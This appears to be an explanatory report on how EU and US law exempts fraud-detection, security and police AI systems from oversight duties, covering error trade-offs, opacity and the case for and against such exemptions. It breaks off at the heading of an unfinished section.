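# Regulatory exemptions for fraud-detection, security and policing AI, and the alignment risks they create

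## What these systems are and how their mistakes are counted

An adversarial-use system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that an organisation uses to detect, stop or investigate people who have a reason to defeat it. Examples include fraud detectors, spam filters, border-screening tools and police face recognition. A fraudster who learns what a bank looks for will try to look different. Most other AI with serious consequences, such as software that detects tumours, faces no such opponent.

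*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the situation as a game between a classifier, which sorts cases into malicious and innocent, and an adversary, who alters malicious cases so that they pass as innocent. Each alteration has some disadvantage for the adversary, who gives up once the disadvantages outweigh the gain. For example, a spammer can pad an email with harmless words, but not so many that the email no longer sells anything. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, gives an example from payments, in which fraudsters find that one huge transaction attracts attention and send many smaller ones instead.

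When laws release adversarial-use systems from duties that similar AI must meet, the usual reason is concern about people who try to outwit the system. This release, called an exemption or carve-out, covers the whole system, which scores everybody, including the large majority who are not trying to outwit it.

### Three examples

The operator is the agency or company that runs the system and acts on its output. The decision subject is the person whom the system scores, flags or clears. The operator runs the system on behalf of a third party, the public. A flag is an output that marks a person, claim or transaction as suspicious, and the threshold is the score at which the system raises a flag.

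In a payment-fraud model the operator is a bank, the decision subject is the customer sending money, and the public is everyone who could lose money to fraud or who needs payments to go through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this arrangement on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, where a transfer settles in seconds and the sender's bank cannot reverse it. The bank scores each outgoing payment and, depending on the score, lets it through, blocks it, or holds it for a human analyst. The hold lasts at most 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and if no analyst has dealt with the case by then, the payment goes through. Staffing can therefore strongly affect what happens to a flagged payment. In the simulation, 52% of the alerts from one fixed rule expired before an analyst dealt with them, and matching the analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived cut that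 to 2% with no extra working time.

The second example is a benefits office. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, an advance before their first regular payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP is the operator and the claimant is the decision subject. The public includes taxpayers and other claimants, who need their money on time. According to the legal magazine Counsel, requests with scores above a threshold go to staff for review. The BBC reported in *Universal Credit* that the payment stays on hold until they have finished. The official who approves or declines the advance does not see the score or know that a model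 made the referral. Claimants flagged by the model and then approved by an official wait a median of one day longer than those approved automatically.

Police face recognition software turns a face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to templates of known people, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In live use, street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The police force is the operator, everyone who walks past is a decision subject, and the public is the local population, which is largely the same people. An alert goes first to a system operator and then, under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* guidance, to a nearby officer, who decides whether to approach the person. An arrest may follow. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 matched the right person. Those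 correct matches led to 962 arrests.

Police also use photographs of unknown suspects to search databases. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) notes that a false match identifies somebody whose picture is in the database. The decision subjects are therefore all the people on file, wherever they were at the time.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) reports a fraud model's results at two thresholds on 118,108 real e-commerce transactions, 4,064 of them fraudulent. Each transaction has one of four outcomes.

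| Outcome | What happened | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Fraud, flagged | 1,141 | 230 |
| False positive | Lawful payment, flagged | 190 | 11 |
| False negative | Fraud, not flagged | 2,923 | 3,834 |
| Correct clearance | Lawful payment, not flagged | 113,854 | 114,033 |

A false positive is an innocent person or lawful act that the system flags, and a false negative is a real offence that it misses. The table follows this usage, which is the usage in fraud and police work. Some legal writing reverses the labels. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) calls a result "positive" when it is good for the person it affects, so someone undeservedly refused counts as a false negative.

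The stricter threshold spared 179 lawful payments but let through 911 more frauds, about five for each payment spared. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable with any given model. Fraudulent payments get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap because some honest purchases look odd and some thefts look ordinary. Raising the threshold therefore spares more lawful payments but lets through more fraud, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs a score that separates the two groups better.

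The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured the same trade-off for police cameras. It used footage of 401 volunteers who had walked repeatedly past live police systems in London and Cardiff, close to 4,000 passes in all. The laboratory ran the footage once with the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and once against a list of about 180,000 other people's images. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised the volunteers on 93.8% of passes when they were on the list and raised a false alert on 1.20% of passes when they were not. At a threshold of 63, it recognised them on 83.1% of passes and raised no false alerts. The operator also chooses how many faces to look for, which affects the rate of false alerts. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects one false alert in 5,700 passes with 18,000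 images on the list, and one in 57,000 with 1,800.

Where should the line go? Dalvi and colleagues give the standard answer. Let *p* be the probability that a case is malicious, *a* the harm of flagging an innocent case rather than clearing it, and *b* the benefit of catching a malicious case rather than missing it. Flagging is worthwhile when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *a* / *b*

The result then depends on the values given to *a* and *b*, and two fraud papers from 2026 use very different ones. Bourla tries an industry weighting in which one wrongly declined purchase counts as much as 13 missed frauds. On that weighting, a flag is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud exceeds 13/14, or about 93%, and the looser threshold in the table is worse than having no fraud model at all. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that a wrong block does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. That comes to about 90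 reais for a transfer of 1,975 reais, the average size of an accepted fraud claim on Pix. With those figures in the formula, and ignoring the small share of stolen money that victims recover, a block is worthwhile once the chance of fraud passes roughly 4%. More than 95% of the payments the bank blocks right at that threshold would be honest.

Part of the difference is real, since nobody can call back an instant transfer. But the two calculations also count different losses. The weight of 13 stands for the future business a seller loses when an offended customer leaves, while the *PixSim* figure is an assumed harm to the customer. Someone has to choose these numbers, because the model doesn't produce them. In policing, the College of Policing lets a senior officer in each force set the acceptable number of false alerts, and advises keeping it below one per 1,000 people in most deployments.

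### Counting errors in a working system

Bourla and the laboratory could fill in all four outcomes because they knew the truth about each case beforehand, which operators usually do not. Zeimarani and colleagues note that once a bank blocks a payment, nobody observes whether it was fraud. A fraud the bank misses is discovered only if the victim notices and complains. A police force cannot tell how many wanted people walked past its cameras unrecognised, so the College of Policing says a force can measure its hit rate only by sending known people past the cameras.

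DWP partly solves this problem by mixing randomly chosen requests with those the model flags and having officials review both without knowing which is which. In 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample, which shows that its scores carry information. The result is weaker evidence about how many flagged claimants are innocent, because three times a low rate can still be a low rate, and DWP's estimate of fraud and error in advances for that year ranges from nothing to £60 million. The comparison also relies on officials' decisions, which may be wrong.

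The same number of errors can look large or small depending on the total it is compared with. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were about one in 200 of all its alerts. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which makes sense only as a share of all the faces the cameras scanned, about three million. The first figure is more useful to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert, and the second to a passer-by wondering about the risk of being stopped. Neither figure measures guilt, because a correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist. More than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest.

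An error profile records how often each kind of error occurs, overall and for each group of people. Averages can hide differences between groups. In the National Physical Laboratory's test at threshold 45, with the largest watchlist, the software raised false alerts on 5.02% of passes by Black women and on none of those by White women.

### Three kinds of opacity

Outsiders may struggle to check such figures because the operator chooses to keep information secret, a vendor claims trade secrecy, or nobody can fully understand the model. People often call all three problems "the black box", but they have different causes and need different remedies.

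DWP's model is a clear case of operator secrecy, because the department names no outside supplier and so has no vendor to protect. It publishes the model's purpose, its general type and a fairness assessment, but withholds the architecture, the training data and how often the tool runs. The usual reason for such secrecy is to prevent gaming, in which people change how they appear to the system, but not what they are or do, to get a result they don't deserve. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector machine learning in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency was willing to say which sectors the agency modelled for fraud, but feared that the model would lose its usefulness if the agency published its weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts.

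Trade secrecy protects a company against its competitors. It can become an issue wherever an operator buys its system, as UK police forces mostly do with face recognition, from firms such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. Cofone and Strandburg consider a claim of trade secrecy weak when the government has already paid for the development under a contract, and more plausible when the product is sold off the shelf. How much secrecy matters in practice depends on how the system was procured. Veale's interviewees did not raise it as a problem, and many of their systems were built in-house or under contracts that left the rights with the agency.

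The last kind is technical, and arises when a model learns so many parameters from data that even its builders cannot follow how a given input leads to a given output. This is partly a matter of choice. Staff at two tax agencies told Veale they could build neural networks but often picked simpler models they could explain to colleagues. A contractor scoring gang members for a city police force began with 18,000 variables and cut them to eight, "because it's important to see how it works".

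A model's errors can be measured even if the model is proprietary and no one can interpret how it works. The National Physical Laboratory could count the errors of Corsight's software without knowing its inner workings, as long as it had permission to run the software on people whose identities it knew. An operator that refuses such access can hide the error profile of even the simplest model.

### What alignment means here

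Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it is meant to serve want from it. An adversarial-use system is meant to serve the public, who want offenders caught and everyone else left alone. No threshold achieves both, so the public also has an interest in how the operator balances the two.

A mismatch can enter through the model because no system observes fraud or criminal intent directly. Each relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the operator wants to know. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past requests, so a high score means that a request resembles those that earlier checks treated as fraud. The model cannot learn from fraud that those checks missed. A police modeller gave Veale a starker example. After a tip-off, officers had begun to look for human trafficking at car washes, where they had rarely looked before. The department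 then built a model to predict trafficking hotspots, and it pointed to car washes because it had learned from where officers had looked.

The operator's interests are another source of mismatch. A shop that wrongly declines a purchase may lose the customer, so it has a reason to care about false positives. Benefits claimants and pedestrians stopped by the police cannot go elsewhere. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acting for others has different interests and the others cannot fully observe that person's actions. In their account, the public is the principal and the operator is its agent, even when the operator is a private firm, because the law gives firms duties towards the public in such decisions. Such an agent may work hardest on the errors that outsiders notice.

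Outside checks on testing, data and records are the usual way to detect either mismatch, and exemptions weaken these checks. The argument for weakening them is that some of the people being scored are hostile and would exploit whatever they learned. The question is whether that presumption of hostility justifies weaker oversight of a system that scores everyone, and what goes wrong when oversight is weaker.

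## What the law exempts and what still applies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which remain legal. The provider of a high-risk system, whoever develops it or sells it under their own name, must test it, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and make it possible for people to oversee it. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor the system and usually has to tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them.

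Adversarial-use systems can avoid some or all of the Act's requirements. Some fall outside the Act, and others fall outside only its high-risk category. Many police systems stay in that category, but the police often don't have to tell people about them, and their entries in the EU's register are secret. Older systems have extra years to comply, and some may never have to. A police system with a secret register entry must still meet the same technical requirements as any other high-risk system, whereas a bank's fraud detector outside the high-risk category doesn't have to meet any of them.

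The Act does not bind British bodies such as DWP and the Metropolitan Police, but their systems are useful test cases because the Act would apply to similar systems in EU countries.

### National security

Article 2(3) exempts from the Act any system that is on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence services. This is the current wording, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

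The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) consider a system intended for both the police and an intelligence service. The provider must treat the system as high-risk if the Act lists the police use as high-risk, but the intelligence service has no duties as its operator. The intelligence service can therefore use software that has met the high-risk requirements without having to monitor it. If an intelligence service investigates ordinary crimes, however, the Act can apply to that part of its work.

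Governments can decide, within limits, what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

### Outside the high-risk category

Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, covers eight areas, including policing, border control and access to essential services. Only the specific uses listed within each area count as high-risk, so a system can avoid the high-risk duties without an exemption if its use is not listed. A payment-fraud model like the one simulated for Pix would avoid them in Europe because no entry covers decisions to block a transfer.

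Policing has a similar gap. Several entries cover systems that assess or profile people, but the European Commission excludes systems that only map places. One of its examples is software that estimates the terrorist threat to a district full of government buildings. The trafficking model that flagged car washes would probably be excluded too, although officers using it could keep returning to the same businesses.

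Systems that detect financial fraud, by contrast, have an express exemption in point 5(b) of Annex III, which otherwise covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Recital 58, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more narrowly to fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law". The Commission's draft omits that qualification when it cites the recital as showing that fraud detectors "should not be classified as high-risk in general". The omission may not matter, since the exemption itself has no such qualification, but the recital's wording gives a court some reason to read the exemption more narrowly than the Commission does.

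Under a related exclusion in recital 59, the systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings do not count as police systems. The same applies to the administrative systems of financial intelligence units, which analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

These exclusions require less documentation than the Act's ordinary route out of the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can argue that it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then write down its assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system. Providers cannot use this route for systems that profile people. A fraud detector exempted from the list needs neither a written assessment nor a register entry, even if it profiles every applicant.

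### The bank, the benefits office and the tax office

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help providers and regulators apply the list. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that even final guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the firm expects national regulators to follow them.

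A bank's tool qualifies for the fraud exemption if detecting fraud is its main purpose. The European Commission's typical example is software that looks for forged identity documents or altered bank statements in credit applications. Such a tool stays exempt "even if its output may be used for the creditworthiness assessment".

Suppose a bank refuses loans to two people, one because a credit model predicts that he will not repay and the other because a fraud model flags her bank statements as suspicious. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to assess how the credit model affects fundamental rights before using it, and the first applicant will be able to ask what part it played in the decision. The second applicant will have neither protection under the Act.

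This part of the draft is hard to reconcile with the rest. Elsewhere the Commission says that when several AI systems jointly influence a decision about someone, regulators should assess them as one, so that providers cannot avoid their duties by splitting a system into parts. A fraud model whose score feeds a credit model looks like such a combination. The draft also uses a fraud-detection system's main purpose to decide whether it is high-risk, but for systems that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the Commission says the main purpose is irrelevant and the system is high-risk if assessing creditworthiness is any of its purposes.

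The likely explanation is that point 5(b) expressly exempts only fraud detection. But the provider defines what a system is for, so a bank that develops its own tool has considerable influence over whether the exemption applies.

Tools that monitor for money laundering are also usually outside the high-risk category, but for a different reason. The Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud, so the fraud exemption does not cover them. They are outside the category because monitoring for money laundering is not a credit assessment, and so is not on the list of high-risk uses. A tool that also assesses credit can be high-risk.

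Insurance has no exemption for fraud detection. A life or health insurer's pricing system is still high-risk if it includes a fraud-detection feature, although the feature can fall outside the high-risk category if it counts as a separate system. Software that checks health-insurance claims is not high-risk under the insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list.

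A benefits office gets no exemption. One example in the draft is a system that flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent, after which a case handler takes over. The Commission classes this system as high-risk despite the case handler's involvement, because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. An EU equivalent of DWP's model for benefit advances would probably be high-risk for the same reason, provided the benefit counted as essential.

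A tax office's AI tool can be high-risk if the office uses it to detect crimes, because the office is then acting as a law-enforcement body. The Commission excludes tools for administrative checks from the policing category, and gives the example of a customs system that estimates whether goods comply with food-safety or product rules. A government cannot make an offence non-criminal just by calling it administrative, because courts also look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A heavy tax surcharge may therefore count as criminal.

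The tax exclusion also applies only to the policing category. Some tax offices pay benefits too, and a fraud score for those payments should fall under the benefits entry.

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tool that looks for forged documents in loan applications | No | Fraud exemption |
| Bank tool that looks for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | Not on the list |
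| Health insurer's pricing system with a fraud feature | Yes | No fraud exemption for insurance |
| Health insurer's tool for checking claims | No | Not on the list |
| Benefits office's fraud flags | Yes | A flag affects access to the benefit |
| Tax office's tool for administrative checks | Not as a police system | Not criminal law enforcement |
| Customs tool that profiles people suspected of crimes | Yes | Criminal law enforcement |

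The Commission's reasoning about benefits depends on how a flag affects someone's livelihood, not on whether applicants have a reason to cheat. The same reasoning seems to apply to banks, since the draft counts bank accounts, payment services and loans among the essential private services, and a fraud flag can cut someone off from all of them.

### Police exceptions to the face-recognition ban

Article 5 of the Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to stop a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack that is under way or foreseeable. Finally, they may use it to look for suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

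These exceptions come with many conditions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full. The country must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They can use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and cannot make a decision that legally harms a person based only on a match. They must also notify two regulators of each use, leaving out sensitive operational details.

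In an EU country, a deployment like the Metropolitan Police's would therefore need a permitted purpose and outside approval. This exemption leaves far more supervision in place than the bank exemption, because the system is still classified as high-risk and an independent authority reviews each use.

The ban covers only live recognition. When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect, the system is high-risk and they generally need approval within 48 hours. The Act does not require approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if police base it on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A false match in such a search can point to anyone in the database.

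Article 5 also bans systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The police can still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

### Notice and explanation

Article 50 sets out four disclosure duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Operators must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by their physical features. They must also label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

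Each duty has an exception for systems authorised by law to detect, prevent or investigate crime, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are final, unlike the draft on high-risk systems, but neither document is binding. With legal authorisation, a police force could run an undercover chatbot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods. A chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself as AI. Because the exception depends on legal authorisation, a company that investigates its customers on its own initiative cannot assume it qualifies.

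None of the four duties in Article 50 covers live face recognition. The article applies to systems that read emotions or sort people into groups, but not to systems that identify them. A passer-by who wants to know about police cameras has to rely on data protection law.

Separately from Article 50, operators of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must normally tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. For police systems, Article 26(11) instead applies the EU's directive on police data, which allows police to delay or withhold this information. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, except where another law restricts it, but people have little reason to ask for one if they don't know that a system flagged them. The European Commission calls transparency a prerequisite for people to recognise when these systems are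 in use.

### The register that the public cannot see

Providers must register most systems on the Annex III list in an EU database before use, and public bodies must register that they use them. High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a secure section of the database, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, an official online copy of the current text. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems, usually the data protection authorities, can see that section.

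The secret entries are also shorter than the public ones. They list the names of the provider and the system, and the system's purpose, status and the countries where it is available. They omit the description of the data the system uses and how it works, any certificate from an outside assessor, the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for use. When a police force registers its use of a system, it also omits the summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.

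Concern about helping offenders could explain why the public cannot see this information, but it does not explain why the information is missing from the register's secure section, which only supervisors can open. Supervisors can still demand the documents, but they have to know what to ask for.

A benefits office's fraud system would be listed in the public section with all these details. DWP keeps its training data secret, but an EU benefits office will have to briefly describe the information its system uses.

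### More time to comply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and many national regulators were not ready. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

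| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems on the Annex III list, including policing and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older components of large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as older if it was on the market or in use before the relevant duties began. For components of the large EU databases, the cut-off is 2 August 2027. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The 2026 amendments did not change their deadline.

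The European Union also clarified that the grace period covers a type of system, not just individual copies. If a company sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Companies may therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them. This could be a particular problem for fraud detection, where operators often update their models because fraudsters change tactics. The Act does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

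The delay does not affect the bans in Article 5, most of which have applied since February 2025. It also leaves the disclosure duties in Article 50 unchanged, apart from a short transition period for marking synthetic content.

### Exemptions in the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, was stricter about fraud detection than the European Commission's draft. It excluded anti-fraud technology from its high-risk category only if the technology did not use face recognition and did not make, or act as a substantial factor in, important decisions such as those about loans, jobs or housing. A fraud score that led a lender to refuse a loan could therefore have been high-risk in Colorado, but would not be under the Commission's draft.

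Another clause, however, said that nothing in the law restricted a company's ability to prevent or detect fraud by means other than face recognition, so a company could have argued that a particular duty interfered with that ability. Colorado replaced the law shortly before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, in May, and it takes effect in January 2027.

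California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, have a narrower exemption. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on lending or employment, must notify people in advance and explain on request how the technology reached its result. They can leave out details that would weaken their defences against fraud or security attacks, but must still provide the rest. The rules do not cover government agencies, or fraud flags where a human reviewer actually makes the decision. The European Commission classes such flags as high-risk when a benefits office uses them.

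A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including testing before use and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must first find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the White House budget office. The memorandum does not cover national-security systems.

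Someone has to justify this kind of waiver for each system and can later withdraw it. The EU's fraud exemption instead covers every bank's fraud detector, without anyone having to show that the high-risk duties would make it less effective.

### What the remaining law covers

How much it matters that a system is outside the AI Act's high-risk category varies a good deal from one operator to another. In *AI Act*, its overview of the law, the European Commission describes earlier legislation as giving some protection but as "insufficient" for the particular problems of AI. The Commission proposed the Act, so it has an interest in saying so.

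The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers banks, benefits offices and tax offices doing administrative work. The EU left the GDPR's protections in place when it amended the AI Act. An operator that profiles people extensively must first assess the risks to them, although it need not publish the assessment. People can ask for the data an operator holds about them. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

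Article 22 gives limited protection against fraud flags, because a flag usually goes to a human reviewer. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023), ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that staff nearly always follow, but it would be harder to apply to a system like DWP's, where the official who decides does not see the score.

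The GDPR also has exemptions. Its preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise fully automated decisions. Article 23 lets governments restrict people's rights to information to protect criminal investigations, tax collection or social security, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A company cannot simply refuse to explain an automated decision because of trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

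Police work comes under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. It forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, and it requires safeguards for automated decisions. But the police can withhold information if disclosing it might obstruct an investigation. A person who cannot see their file can ask the data protection authority to check it, and may learn only that the authority has done so.

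Under EU payments law, a bank must also tell the customer when it refuses to carry out a payment and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any mistake, unless another law forbids it. Anti-money-laundering law, for example, forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported to the authorities.

From July 2027, new EU rules will require a bank that uses an automated system in its money-laundering checks to have a person meaningfully involved before it rejects a customer or ends the relationship. The customer will be able to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights will not cover any report the bank makes to the authorities. These customers will therefore have a more explicit right to an explanation than many people flagged by fraud models. Bank supervisors also examine models, but they focus mainly on whether a bank is financially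 sound and controls crime, and much less on how many innocent customers it flags.

Discrimination law still applies to exempt systems, but a claimant needs evidence that a system treats some groups worse. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias. For other systems, the European Union now allows providers and operators to process sensitive data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to. The bodies that enforce equality law may also lack evidence. The AI Act lets them obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act, but an exempt fraud detector has no such documents. They can still use any powers they have under other laws, but a bank that uses the detector may never have measured how its error rates differ between groups.

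People have the least protection from national-security systems, because national security is outside the scope of EU law and so the GDPR and the police directive do not cover it. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, and the Convention requires governments to show that any interference with privacy is lawful and necessary.

Courts can stop a system under the European Convention on Human Rights even where no law on AI applies. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from many public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders had no adequate way to check the system.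 By then the legislation was more than five years old. The claimants were campaigners, a trade union and two well-known writers, and none had to show that SyRI had flagged them.

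## The arguments for exempting them

The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret because it feared that people would adapt to it. The main argument for exempting adversarial-use systems starts from the same fear, but it needs several more steps to reach its conclusion. It has four premises:

1. People who know how a system watches them will change their behaviour to avoid detection.
2. Complying with legal duties would give them information they could use to do so.
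3. The offences that the system then missed would do more harm than the errors the duties would have prevented.
4. No milder measure would protect the information.

All four premises must hold for the same duty. If explaining decisions would reveal a bank's methods, that is a reason to limit explanations, but not to let the bank stop keeping records. The EU's fraud exemption removes all the high-risk duties at once, so the argument supports it only if the premises hold for each duty.

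### What each premise needs

Few people doubt that some offenders adapt. A 2025 threat assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that AI makes criminal operations easier to scale up and "harder to detect", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*. But the premise also requires that offenders learn something from disclosure that they could not find out by trial and error, and can act on it without giving up the offence. Fraudsters who split one large payment into many small ones do not need disclosure, because they can see which payments go through. A landlord who hides rental income might learn that the tax office checks the land register, but he cannot take his flats off it. How much offenders gain from disclosure probably differs a good deal between spam, tax and policing.

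Information helps offenders only if it reaches them and is specific enough to act on. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol has refused to give journalists its data protection impact assessments for AI tools, arguing that the details could put "crime actors in an advantageous situation". The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, has said in preliminary findings that Europol did not explain how disclosure would concretely endanger its operations. Europol may be right about some of the contents, since a list of the words a model looks for in messages would help people avoid those words. But it is hard to see how anyone could exploit a description of how the agency checked for bias.

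The comparison of harms depends on numbers that operators rarely have. Let *D* be the number of extra offences that go undetected because the operator complies with a duty, and *E* the number of wrongful flags the duty prevents. With *a* again the harm of a wrongful flag and *b* the benefit of catching an offence, the premise holds when

*b* × *D* > *a* × *E*

If a duty let 100 more frauds through, it would have to spare about 2,200 honest customers to be worthwhile on the figures that Zeimarani and colleagues assume for Pix, but only eight on the industry weighting that Bourla tries. Even people who agree on the weights still have to estimate *D* and *E*, and an operator cannot know how many wrongful flags a duty would prevent without measuring how many the system produces. The premise therefore cannot justify an exemption from measuring errors, because it depends on the results of that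 measurement. *D* can also be negative, since a test may reveal offences that the model misses, and the operator can then fix the model.

The last premise fails if a less drastic measure would protect the information. An operator could show documents only to a supervisor, publish them without the sensitive parts, or wait until an investigation is over before telling a suspect. The EU already relies on such measures for the police. Most police systems stay in the high-risk category, and their register entries are secret. If confidential supervision can work for software that helps police find terrorists, banks need to explain why it would not work for software that looks for altered bank statements.

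### What each duty would reveal

The table goes through the main duties on high-risk systems under the AI Act and asks what an offender would learn if everyone complied.

| Duty | What it involves | Who gets the information | Use to an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies what could go wrong and reduces the risks | Provider; supervisor on request | None, unless the file leaks |
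| Data quality | The provider checks the data for errors, gaps and bias | Provider; supervisor on request | None, unless the file leaks |
| Accuracy testing | The provider measures accuracy and states it in the instructions for use | Provider, operator and supervisor | Little from overall rates; more from a list of what the system misses |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can understand, question and override the output | Operator | None, unless staff rotas leak |
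| Logging | The system records its own operation | Provider and operator; supervisor on request | None |
| Registration | The provider describes the system in an EU database | The public, except for police and border systems | Some, depending on the detail |
| Notice | The operator tells people that the system helps make decisions about them | Decision subjects | Little if everyone gets it; a lot if it alerts a suspect |
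| Explanation | The operator explains the system's part in a decision | The person who asks | Potentially a lot |

An organisation can comply with the first five duties in the table without disclosing anything to the public. Registration can make information public, including accuracy test results, because public register entries include the instructions for use. A benefits office's overall error rate would be of little help to a fraudster, but a breakdown showing that the system rarely catches one type of false claim might be useful. The office could leave the breakdown out of the public entry and still give it to the supervisor.

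The case for an exemption from notice requirements depends mostly on when the notice is given. A suspect who learns halfway through an investigation that the police are profiling him can destroy evidence. But most fraudsters already assume that a benefits office scores every application, so a general statement confirming it would give them little new information.

Explanations are the most sensitive, because a fraud ring could submit many applications and compare the answers. But they can also help honest people, such as a loan applicant who learns that her bank statement looked altered and can then send a better copy. An operator could explain which document caused the problem without saying how the software detects forgeries, much as California's rules allow.

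The leaks in the table raise a fair objection. A file listing a model's known weaknesses would be valuable to criminals, and every copy must be protected. But a careful provider needs such a file whether or not the law requires it, so the duty adds only the risk from sharing it with a supervisor. For police forces that develop their own systems, Article 78 of the Act limits that risk by keeping the technical documentation on police premises and letting only supervisory staff with security clearance see it. The civil-liberties group Statewatch makes the opposite complaint in *Automating Authority*, that the Act gives the police control over supervisors' access to these documents.

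### Testing in secret

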